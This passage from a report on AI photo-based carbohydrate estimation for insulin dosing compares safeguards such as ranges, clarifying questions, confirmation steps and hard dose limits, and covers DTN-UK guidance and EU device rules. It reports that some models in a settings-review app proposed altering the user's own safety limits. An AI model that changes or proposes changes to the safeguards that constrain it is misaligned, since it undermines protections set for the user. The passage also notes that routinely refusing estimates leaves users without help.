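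Detecting unfamiliar photographs has the same drawback if the app always responds by refusing to give an estimate. Lian's check flagged more than 95% of the studio portions, so an app built on that cafeteria model might refuse almost every meal at home. Asking the user a question or widening the range would be more useful.

### Ranges, questions and limits

The alternatives to refusal catch different mistakes. The table compares them on three earlier examples: Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of 484 g for a paella, Claude's repeated estimate of 28 g for a sandwich whose true value was 40 g, and Claude's confusion of scrambled eggs with pasta.

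| Safeguard | Paella at 484 g | Sandwich at 28 g | Eggs taken for pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range from repeated queries | usually exposes it | misses it | exposes it only if answers differ |
| Confirming the food first | misses it | misses it | catches it |
| Carbohydrate from a label | catches it if there is one | catches it | catches it if there is one |
| Second photograph | probably exposes it | may miss it | may catch it |
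| Maximum dose | limits the harm | misses it | may miss it |

Street favours ranges but warned in August 2026, in Diabettech's *Bolt AI into your loop*, that "a narrow range around a wrong number reads as confidence." His example is the sandwich, where a very narrow range might make a user less likely to question the estimate than a single figure would. The objection applies to ranges from repeated queries but not to ranges based on measured errors, which would be wide for foods the model often gets wrong.

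It is unclear whether people dose better with a range. They might always enter the midpoint, and then the range would change nothing. Participants in the SNAQ trial usually overrode the app's single figure, but that is weak evidence of how they would use a range. A fair test would show two groups the same weighed meals, give one group single figures and the other ranges, and compare what they enter. It should include some narrow ranges that are wrong, to test Street's warning.

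An app can reduce the uncertainty by asking questions that the user can answer. *In Conversation with…. Carb Counting with AI* describes how Diabettech asked several chatbots about a large cookie in July 2025. Almost all of them pointed out that its size, weight and ingredients were unknown. An app could turn such remarks into questions. For the sandwich, asking "How much carbohydrate does the packet give per slice?" would remove the uncertainty, but asking whether it is a cheese sandwich would not. For chicken with rice, the app should ask about the rice, since the chicken contains almost no carbohydrate.

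Weighing the food helps when there is no label. CarbCam lets users mark a coin or a die as a size reference. Taking more photographs is easier than weighing but may not be enough. Diabettech found that Carbetic, which uses three photographs, still misjudged the bread in a cheese sandwich. An app could also use the person's own records. CarbCam shows the three most similar past meals with their glucose curves, which may help a regular user more than another estimate.

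Diabettech recommends that an app show the food and have the user confirm it before any figure appears. Someone who sees "45 g" first may pay less attention to the food's name. FoodFinder and CarbCam's transfer to AAPS both fill in the carbohydrate field, which Street says an app should never do. If the field is empty, the user has to type the number, which gives them another chance to notice that it is absurd. They can mistype 45 as 54, but an app can catch that by comparing the entry with its own range.

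Hard limits on doses protect against the worst mistakes. At 1 unit per 10 g, the 484 g answer would lead to a dose of 48 units, and a 10-unit maximum would remove most of the danger. The same limit would still allow 7.4 units for the sandwich, based on GPT-5.4's average estimate of 74 g, although the correct dose would be 4 units. A limit based on the person's history could be tighter. One reader of Diabettech's April post advised people not to enter 480 g if they had never eaten that much, and software could apply the same test to every entry.

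The model must not be able to change these limits. Street ran a settings-review app 490 times on his own data with 11 models, and three of the models proposed a total of 40 different pairs of values for his safety limits. If an app accepts such proposals, the limits no longer protect the user from the model.

An app can also avoid giving grams. Libre Assist, a feature of Abbott's glucose-sensor app, gives a meal a green, yellow or orange score for its likely effect on glucose, according to Abbott's *How does Libre Assist work?*. Users can't enter that colour into a dose calculator. For people on automated insulin delivery, an app could suggest a preset meal size instead, since presets worked nearly as well as counting grams in the SMASH trial.

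### Professional advice and medical-device rules

In January 2026, the Diabetes Technology Network UK (DTN-UK) published a statement on general-purpose language models, written by Street. DTN-UK accepts that the models may help with initial carbohydrate estimates from photographs, but says they cannot safely give definitive medical advice or recommend insulin doses. Its nine policy points include checking answers against reliable real-world data, carefully reviewing any suggested change to insulin, and giving the model specific information such as food weight. DTN-UK warns against relying on AI for critical, time-sensitive decisions, especially insulin adjustments.

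In a later summary on Diabettech, in April, Street wrote that DTN-UK had said such models "must never be used as autonomous advisory calculators for insulin delivery." The DTN-UK statement is less strict and contains no such sentence. It allows a photo estimate as a starting point that the user checks, which is close to FoodFinder's and CarbCam's own descriptions. It doesn't cover how an app should display uncertainty.

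Street, an informed patient advocate but not a regulator, also explains in his August post when he thinks European medical-device law applies. In his reading, that depends on the software's intended purpose, judged by how its makers present it, and not on where the calculation runs. Rule 11 of the EU regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa, or in the stricter class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health. Street counts severe hypoglycaemia as serious damage.

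10BE states that CarbCam is not a medical device and that nobody should base an insulin dose solely on its results. In Street's reading, such a disclaimer only partly determines whether an app is a medical device, because the makers' other statements about it also count. Street says Apple separately requires drug dosage calculators in its App Store to come from an approved body, such as a drug manufacturer, hospital or university, or to have approval from the US Food and Drug Administration or a foreign counterpart.

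Street argues that people who compile open-source code for their own use are not placing a device on the market, even if the code calls a commercial model through their own account. Someone who runs a shared service for other users does place a device on the market, and becomes a manufacturer. This distinction makes calibration harder to check. FoodFinder stores the model's original figure and confidence on the user's phone, where the developer can't see them. A shared service could collect these records and compare them with what users entered, but its operator would take on a manufacturer's duties and be responsible for a database of people's health records. The comparison would also show only where users disagreed with the model, and someone would still have to weigh the food to learn which was right.
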